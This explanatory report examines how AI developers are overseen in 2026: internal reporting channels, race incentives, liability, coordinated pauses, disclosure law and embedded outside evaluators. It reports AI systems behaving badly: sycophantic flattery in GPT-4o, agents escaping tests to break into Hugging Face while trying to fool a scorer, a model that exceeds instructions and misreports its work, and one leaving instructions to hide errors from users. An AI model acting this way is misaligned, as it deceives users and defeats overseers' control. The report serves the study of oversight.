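Company policies can add their own reporting channels. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer. That helps an employee who sees colleagues skip a required test, but it is less useful to one who thinks the policy itself permits something dangerous.

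Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only four people know how a model behaved in one test, an executive who reads about it can guess who wrote the report. The more detail the author removes to protect herself, the harder it is for directors to investigate. OpenAI's directors had a related problem with Sutskever's secret memos in 2023.

### Written rules for talking to evaluators

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". Anthropic faced a similar problem when it gave METR staff employee-like access, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR staff, apart from some restricted categories. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer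 data, legally privileged material and model architecture (a model's internal design) as off limits.

An employee who stays within those limits can point to a rule if anybody objects. But the exception for architecture covers what most worried the dismissed OpenAI researchers, which was new designs that would hide a model's reasoning. Under Anthropic's rule, someone with the same fear could presumably tell METR that a model had become harder to monitor, but not explain the design responsible. Anthropic's reason is that such details have a high risk of leaking, and a leak could help competitors build the same thing.

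OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four outside organisations in November. It chooses which staff some of them may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the team at Apollo Research, one of the four, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

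This is clearer than anything Korbak says he had, but a clear rule can also deter people, because an employee with a complaint about her managers now knows that the company will find out if she goes to Apollo. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

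METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An evaluator could then use what an employee said as a lead, search the company's logs for evidence, and publish that evidence without identifying the employee. This would require enough access to search the logs without first telling management what the evaluator was looking for.

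## How do competition, money and deadlines weaken oversight?

When two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models, executives cited the release timetable in response. A timetable can be tight because a rival is about to launch, because investors expect revenue, or because managers earn bonuses and promotions for launching on time. These pressures usually all favor a faster launch, but a remedy for one may not affect the others. For example, changing a manager's bonus will not slow down a rival.

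### Why two firms rush when both would rather check

Suppose two firms are each about to release a model and can either check it thoroughly or rush. The table shows what each firm gains, with firm A's payoff first. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B checks | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between checking a model carefully and rushing its release, and score each outcome by how good it is for them. If B checks, A gets 3 by checking and 4 by rushing, because rushing lets it reach customers first. If B rushes, A gets 1 by checking and 2 by rushing. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both rush and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both checked. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

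These payoffs cover only the two firms. If each rushed release also did 3 units of expected harm to the public, two rushing firms would gain 4 units between them and cause 6 units of harm. An agreement to check would raise each firm's payoff from 2 to 3, but the firms would still have no reason to count the harm to the public, so they might agree on less checking than the public would want.

The result also assumes that customers don't care which firm rushed. If a firm that rushed alone lost enough business to end up with 2.5 instead of 4, it would do better to check when its rival checks. Both firms might still rush if each expected the other to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's strategy as an attempt to create something like this, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. He now thinks that reducing the risks also requires slower progress.

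Firms that face this choice repeatedly can do better than the table suggests. Each could promise to check for as long as the other does. A firm that broke the promise would gain 1 immediately and lose 1 in every later round, so it has no reason to break it if there is always at least an even chance of another round. This works only if the firms can see each other cheat and expect the race to continue. Amodei believes AI has begun to speed up its own development. A firm that expects the winner to be out of reach within a year or two has less reason to worry about later rounds.

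### What people in the industry say about the race

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI development (text reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

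Some company leaders agree with the diagnosis. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause largely because rivals might carry on. In June it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

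The belief that competition leaves no choice is convenient for an executive, because it excuses her for going fast. The statements also describe a general pressure and don't identify a particular check that a company skipped because of a rival. A slowdown might also suit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Still, a company preparing to sell shares takes some risk by telling the public that its industry is moving too fast.

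### Investors, revenue and computing power

A developer without rivals would still have to pay for its computing power. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed, in the eleven months to August 2026, to buy up to $517 billion of computing power. Spread evenly over ten years, for illustration, that would be about $1 billion a week. Delaying a model would not reduce this cost, though the company could use the computers for existing products or safety research in the meantime.

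New models bring in most of an AI company's revenue, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, a digest of news reports by the aggregator HeadTopics that summarizes Anthropic's share prospectus. An unreleased model earns nothing, though it has already cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Investors can see the loss when an executive holds a model back, but the accounts don't show the accident she may have prevented.

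Investors do not always want speed, and they do not always get what they want. In September 2026, Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety concerns, as WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported. That should make it slightly easier for OpenAI to delay a product, although its existing investors still want a return.

Inside a company, products and safety research also compete for the same computers. Jan Leike's safety team at OpenAI had struggled to get enough computing power. When he left in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI did not yet know when its models would reach its safety bar for release, and that it was fine if this delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. That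 did not really answer the complaint about computing power. But almost any research team would like more of it, and outsiders can't tell how badly OpenAI treated Leike's team without figures for what it asked for and received.

Commercial usefulness may also influence which safety research gets done. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 percent, was about training models on human feedback, which also makes products more helpful. They found no papers on the dangers of AI agents interacting with one another, and did not expect companies to become much more interested in the subject.

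Two years later, about 700 cooperating agents attacked Hugging Face. The count of papers doesn't show that the missing research led to the attack, since it stops in 2024 and companies do not publish all their research. But the gap was in a field where a company had little to gain commercially, which is consistent with money influencing the choice of subject.

### One worker with two tasks

An engineer with a launch on Friday has a list of tasks to finish and limited time, and she may never think about rivals or investors. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when an employer rewards such a worker for more than one task.

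In a small version of their model, the engineer puts effort s into speed and effort c into checking. The cost to her is

(s² + c²)/2 + 0.5sc.

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort on a task harder than the one before. The last term makes each unit of checking harder the more she works on speed, and vice versa. The company pays her w for each unit of speed and 1.5 for each unit of checking.

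She adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. This happens for speed when s + 0.5c = w and for checking when c + 0.5s = 1.5. Solving the two equations gives s = 4w/3 − 1 and c = 2 − 2w/3.

| Reward for a unit of speed | Speed | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 |

The engineer stops checking even though the reward for it is still 1.5. The reward for speed is now so high that any effort she spends on checking would leave her worse off. Raising the rewards for a fast launch can therefore reduce checking even if the company keeps all its safety rules and safety bonuses.

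The opposite happens if each task makes the other easier. If the last term were −0.5sc, a higher reward for speed would also lead to more checking. Automated tests of computer code, for example, often save time later, and some safety work at AI developers may do the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Time that safety concerns now limit development as much as the supply of computing power does, according to HeadTopics. If so, better safety work would speed up development. But a month spent trying to make a finished model misbehave mostly delays its release.

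Outsiders can't tell how well the model fits AI developers, because the companies rarely publish how they reward engineers. Executive pay is better documented. Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic's board promised him and his sister Daniela, the company's president, more shares, some of which depend on their staying at the company and some of which are tied to its stock market listing.

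Shares can reward executives for speed, but they also give them a reason to avoid a disaster, which would make the shares worth less. That reason is limited because the shares can lose no more than their full value, however much damage the disaster does to other people. A grant tied to a stock market listing also gives an executive a reason to dislike anything that might delay the listing, including a bad safety report.

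### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

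OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch a model update. The model had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose not to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone, and launched it because users had responded well. The company later described that decision as "the wrong call".

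Users' approval is easier to count than the unease of a few testers, and the same imbalance had affected the model's training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI does not mention a rival or a deadline in its account, so the case is weak evidence that racing causes bad decisions. It is better evidence that a good score can outweigh a vague warning, but even that conclusion needs some caution because the people making the decision also had poor information. None of the testers had specifically warned about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it before launch.

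OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, such as deception, as a reason to block a launch even when users like the model. In September 2026, it had a chance to keep that promise.

### Costly restraint in 2026

If money and rivalry always won, developers would not have held back as much as they did in 2026.

| Developer | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Limited access to its model Mythos | The model had found serious security flaws in widely used software |
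| OpenAI, August | Paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level |
| OpenAI, September | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Shelved the October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | Internal tests found deception and a tendency to exceed instructions |
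| Meta, by September | Delayed its Muse model | Its own concerns about safety and security |
| Anthropic, autumn | Delayed training its next model by six weeks | The incidents of the summer, and Amodei's call to slow down |

Mark Zuckerberg himself gave safety concerns as the reason Meta delayed the launch of Muse AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). HeadTopics reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that OpenAI moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work. OpenAI called its response to the break-in costly and said that it had delayed frontier research, but HeadTopics gives no amount.

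A company with a lead can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. A developer four months ahead, for example, can spend six weeks checking and still be in front. The two-firm game leaves out this possibility because neither firm starts ahead. The remaining difficulty, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, is that each company can slow its own pace but not anyone else's.

It is harder to tell whether the companies held back because they had good incentives or because people were watching. OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its agents escaped. By September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had also publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and lawmakers from both parties had responded.

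The risk of public exposure also gives companies an incentive, perhaps a strong one, to prevent failures, but only those that outsiders are likely to discover. Suppose a failure would cost a company $10 billion in lost business if it became public, and the chance of that is one in five. The expected loss is then only $2 billion, which gives the company much less reason to prevent the failure than certain exposure would. The incentive also weakens when journalists and politicians lose interest.

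OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra because of its own test results, before the model had reached the public, which suggests that something other than scandal prompted the decision. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Shelving it is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, acknowledged that safety decisions involve a "trade-off". But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny.

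Better evidence would be a developer holding back a model, without being pressed to, because of a danger that did not bother its customers. The closest example is Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos three months before the Hugging Face break-in, even though many customers would have paid for the model's ability to find software flaws. The decision also earned Anthropic much attention as a careful company. This was one company's choice about one model, and it is a poor guide to what a developer would do if it were falling behind.

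### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a company compensate the people it injures, so it has to count harm it would otherwise ignore. In the two-firm game, checking becomes the better choice once the expected bill for rushing is more than 1. With a bill of 1.5, a firm that rushes gets 2.5 if its rival checks and 0.5 if its rival rushes. A firm that checks gets 3 and 1, so it does better whatever its rival does, and neither firm has to trust the other.

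The damages a developer can expect to pay depend on whether victims can collect. Victims have to know whose system harmed them, and Hugging Face did not know for several days. Victims then have to show that the developer is legally responsible, perhaps years after the manager who approved the release has left.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a safety check costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The check prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so the public would want the company to run it. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion, so the check saves it only $500 million. A purely self-interested company worth less than $400 billion would skip the check.

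The largest developers may now be above that level. Mint reports that Anthropic's listing could value it at more than $2 trillion. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $2 trillion would have a lot to lose in such a disaster, although its market value might collapse before the victims were paid. Liability gives a much weaker incentive to a small developer with an equally dangerous model, and it is no use against a catastrophe that leaves no functioning courts.

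Insurance could replace a developer's small risk of a huge loss with a regular premium. In the same example, full coverage would cost roughly $10 billion without the check and $5 billion with it. Even the $100 billion developer would save money by doing the check if the law required it to buy this coverage. But the insurer would need to be able to pay out $1 trillion and to know whether the developer had done the check.

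Insurers would probably cap their payouts far below that, leaving the worst disasters uncovered. They also have few past AI accidents to base prices on. If they charged careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance would make things worse, because a careless company could pass part of the cost of its accidents to the insurer. Insurance seems more promising for moderate harms, such as break-ins by stray AI agents, where claims might be common enough for insurers to learn from.

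### Paying people to check

If a rushed launch causes harm, the company is liable, but the manager who rushed it may already have collected her bonus. An obvious remedy is to tie her pay to safety. In the two-task model, a company that pays 3 for speed can bring checking back up from 0 to 0.67 by raising the reward for checking from 1.5 to 2.

Bonuses for checking are hard to design because someone has to measure the checking. A bonus for having no incidents encourages staff to hide them, and a bonus for finding problems encourages them to report trivial ones. If the bonus depends on the number of tests completed, staff have a reason to choose easy tests. When the measure is bad enough, a larger bonus improves the paperwork without improving safety.

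Cutting the reward for speed from 3 to 2 also brings checking back to 0.67, without the company having to measure checking any better. Holmström and Milgrom similarly concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the incentives for tasks that are easy to measure. They also considered giving the tasks to different people. An engineer in the model who only checked would do 1.5 units of checking, however much the company paid others for speed. This supports having separate risk teams, as banks do, provided the company does not also judge those teams by launch dates.

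A board could hold back part of executives' shares for several years and cancel those shares if a review found that the executives had ignored a serious warning. Executives would then have a reason to care about problems that appear after launch. But the board would have to be willing to take money from the people running the company.

### Protecting the safety budget

A protected budget guards safety staff against losing resources each time a launch runs late. OpenAI tried a version of this in July 2023, when it promised Leike's team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, Leike complained that the team could not get enough computing power. A promise like this would be stronger if the board alone could cut the budget and the company published what the team received.

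Someone also has to decide what counts as safety research. Delaney and colleagues note that some research makes models both safer and more useful, with no clear boundary between the two. A company could meet its target with work it would have done anyway and neglect less profitable subjects. A board could reserve part of the budget for those subjects, but even a generous budget does not give the safety team power to stop a launch.

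### Slowing down together

Companies can also try to change the conditions they compete under. Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Developers would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

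In the game, the evaluators matter because they could let each company see whether its rivals are keeping their promises. The promises themselves have to come from the second step.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they meet set safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each company pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In stricter versions, the companies make an agreement, sign up with a shared auditor, or are legally required to pause.

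Courts in the United States usually rule agreements between competitors to limit output illegal without hearing the justification, though they judge most other agreements by weighing benefits against harms. Felstead, a researcher in antitrust law, warns that a court might treat a joint pause by AI developers as an agreement to limit output. Even if a court weighed the pause's benefits and harms, it might not count safety as a benefit, because the Supreme Court once rejected a safety defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding. Features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove that the companies had made an agreement.

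AI companies risk being sued when their leaders publicly discuss slowing down. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. In November a federal judge refused SpaceXAI's request to be separated from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling does not decide whether there was an agreement.

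Amodei wants the government to enable such talks, but critics see this as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the resulting rules would burden newcomers more than established firms. The critics have a point, because a limit on progress could preserve the current ranking of companies, with Anthropic near the top. A narrow exemption for sharing test results and agreeing on safety standards would pose less of this risk than permission to agree on release dates. Felstead also prefers a narrow exemption, with conditions to stop companies from using it for ordinary collusion.

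A law that required every frontier developer to stop at a set level of danger would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with competitors. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace development in the United States.

Legislators would still have to decide how much risk to allow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum level of risk, checked by outside assessors, and gives the example of less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A developer that stayed just under that limit for a year could run up a total risk of about 11 percent. The proposal also assumes that assessors can measure such a risk, but they might struggle to tell 1 percent from 3 percent.

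The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, have shown little enthusiasm for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Congress could bind all American developers without China's agreement. But if those developers believed that a Chinese rival was close behind, each would still have a reason to press for looser rules and to do only the checking the law required.

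## Can outside evaluators and the law hold developers to account?

A legal limit on risk works only if somebody outside the company can tell when a developer has exceeded it. In 2026 outsiders mostly relied on the developers to tell them. OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its own transcripts and published what it found. Some other information came from leaks to journalists. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that allegation is even roughly right, someone who followed the news closely would probably have heard of only a few of the incidents.

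### Which disclosures did the law require?

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

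Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so only the fourth kind could apply. There is a decent argument that it did, because METR thought the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which is arguably a way of deceiving OpenAI, and the test was meant to draw out hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were cheating on a task and that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

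OpenAI's public announcement went beyond what SB 53 required on either reading. Reports under the law go to the state and are exempt from public records requests, and OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to file one. The sightings of May and June probably required no report, because the law does not cover near misses as such. Anthropic's break-ins are also hard to fit into the law's four categories, so its announcement seems to have been largely voluntary too. Data-breach laws do not fill this gap well, because they mostly apply to the organisation that lost the data.

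European law might have required a report sooner. Developers of the most capable models must tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, promised a first report on serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But these duties apply to models on the European market, so they may have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but probably not the unreleased prototype that drove most of the attack. Any report would again have gone to officials, not the public.

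In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its own scheme for reporting misaligned behaviour. The company has published some unflattering findings, including that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Other developers can use such reports to look for the same behaviour in their own models. But OpenAI runs the scheme, so an incident is reported only if its staff notice it and decide to include it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the reports how many incidents occurred.

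### From confidential testing to a desk in the building

Outside evaluators could help hold developers to account if they can investigate independently and publish what they find. For years they could do little of either. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* therefore warns against regarding either model as having passed an audit.

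By November 2025, OpenAI was giving some evaluators early versions of its models and letting them read the models' chains of thought. It still reviewed their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts, which made their own terms and any results from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, but payment never depended on the results.

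Evaluators could say more in 2026. From February, METR examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February analysis of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the overall risk.

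Even so, most outside testing happened shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do damage while only employees are using it. The danger also depends on how well a company monitors its models and responds to alerts, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from more of it, but the July incident supports its first two points.

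An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. METR and Redwood tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they received what they called "a deep level of access" to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws they found in the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

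### Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's compared

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four arrangements, with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
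| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models covertly subvert controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | METR: misbehaviour in one very large training run, and monitoring. Goodfire: the internals of models in training |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can use, with some exclusions | Code, data, training records and intermediate versions for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases | METR: versions and records of the chosen run. Goodfire: "deep access", not further defined |
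| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved | OpenAI mentions discussions with relevant researchers and engineers |
| Internal messages | Presumably some, through internal tools | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| People and duration | Six people. Amodei's plan calls for permanent access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December | METR's first phase covers a single run |
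| Funding | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to offer payment | No payment. OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | METR takes no payment for risk assessments |
| Redaction | Narrow categories. METR can dispute cuts in public | Confidential material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
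| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report on released models only | Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |
| Power to stop work | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these but is not typical of the company's evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the August Risk Report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more than those in the lowest and won't need approval to publish, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

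Model architecture is normally off limits, but Anthropic will generally seek to share the details with METR, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR has also agreed to keep the embedded team's work hidden from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

At OpenAI, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter most. If Transluce found something alarming in a model like the prototype behind the July attack, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings and can also hear its disputes over access. The directors, who can reverse a decision, would then have a source of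 information besides management. If they are willing to act, this is a more direct route to a remedy than a public report.

Apollo has also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. With that explanation, readers can at least discount a conclusion that rests on evidence they aren't allowed to see.

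### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to work on and seven principles for doing so. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify when assessors find that managers ignored a warning, because the delay then mostly helps the managers.

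The November terms do not give assessors employee-like access. Transluce says its own terms are "not comparable" to such access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging tool. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

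OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The practice is new, and a six-week trial is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong. Transluce expects a follow-up with broader access in early 2027. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI gave less than its chief executive had promised, when Anthropic had announced something much closer to that promise a month earlier. Some guidance was also available, including proposals METR had published and a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to describe its working conditions. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is welcome, with credible partners and valuable questions, but falls short of the pledge.

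Access limited to agreed questions works best when someone already knows what to worry about. The July incident shows what an evaluator can miss without access to a developer's Slack messages. If Apollo had been at OpenAI in June on its present terms, and the test had fallen within its agreed scope, it might have found the agents' message board in the records. It would have had more trouble discovering that on-call staff had seen the board and let the run continue. Employees probably discussed this in messages to each other, and Apollo would have had to know whose messages to ask for.

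OpenAI does have reasons to be cautious about letting outside evaluators read employees' messages. The messages could leak, and employees may write less candidly if strangers can read them. A developer could address the second concern by letting evaluators search only messages about a particular incident.

### What a full audit would examine

An embedded evaluator works on terms that the developer negotiates. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed something closer to a financial audit. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by a third party with secure access to non-public information. The auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against the developer's own policies, the law and good industry practice.

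The audit would cover the whole organisation, because a model that passes every test can still be dangerous in a badly run company. Auditors would examine the software, the computing hardware and how people make decisions, including decisions about models that are never released. At OpenAI in July, an audit of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have missed the shared login, the server that linked supposedly isolated tests, and whatever kept the people running incident response from learning about the message board.

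Brundage and colleagues cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether a particular system has the properties claimed, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice in January 2026, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
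| AAL-2 | More about risk across the company, with deeper access and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, taking fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that materially matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels help prevent a common misunderstanding about what passing an audit means. A developer could truthfully advertise that it had passed an audit when the auditor had only confirmed that some numbers in a report matched the files the company supplied. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, since OpenAI chooses which models and tests Transluce can see. METR's work at Anthropic seems nearer to AAL-2, though neither organisation is known to have claimed a level.

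An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They would occasionally review slow-changing things, such as governance, in depth, monitor fast-changing ones automatically, and reassess after every major release or serious incident. For instance, if OpenAI's test environment had passed an audit in June, the rebuilding of its server on 5 July would have been a reason to check it again before the tests resumed.

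The proposal is still largely a design, and nobody has shown that its top two levels can be reached. Several of its authors work at organisations that assess AI developers, including Apollo, METR and Transluce. These organisations would gain influence if audits became normal, but they also know better than most people what companies currently withhold from them.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for money, access or future work has a reason to go easy on it, even if no one asks her to. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters. A company could choose the evaluator that gave it the least trouble last time.

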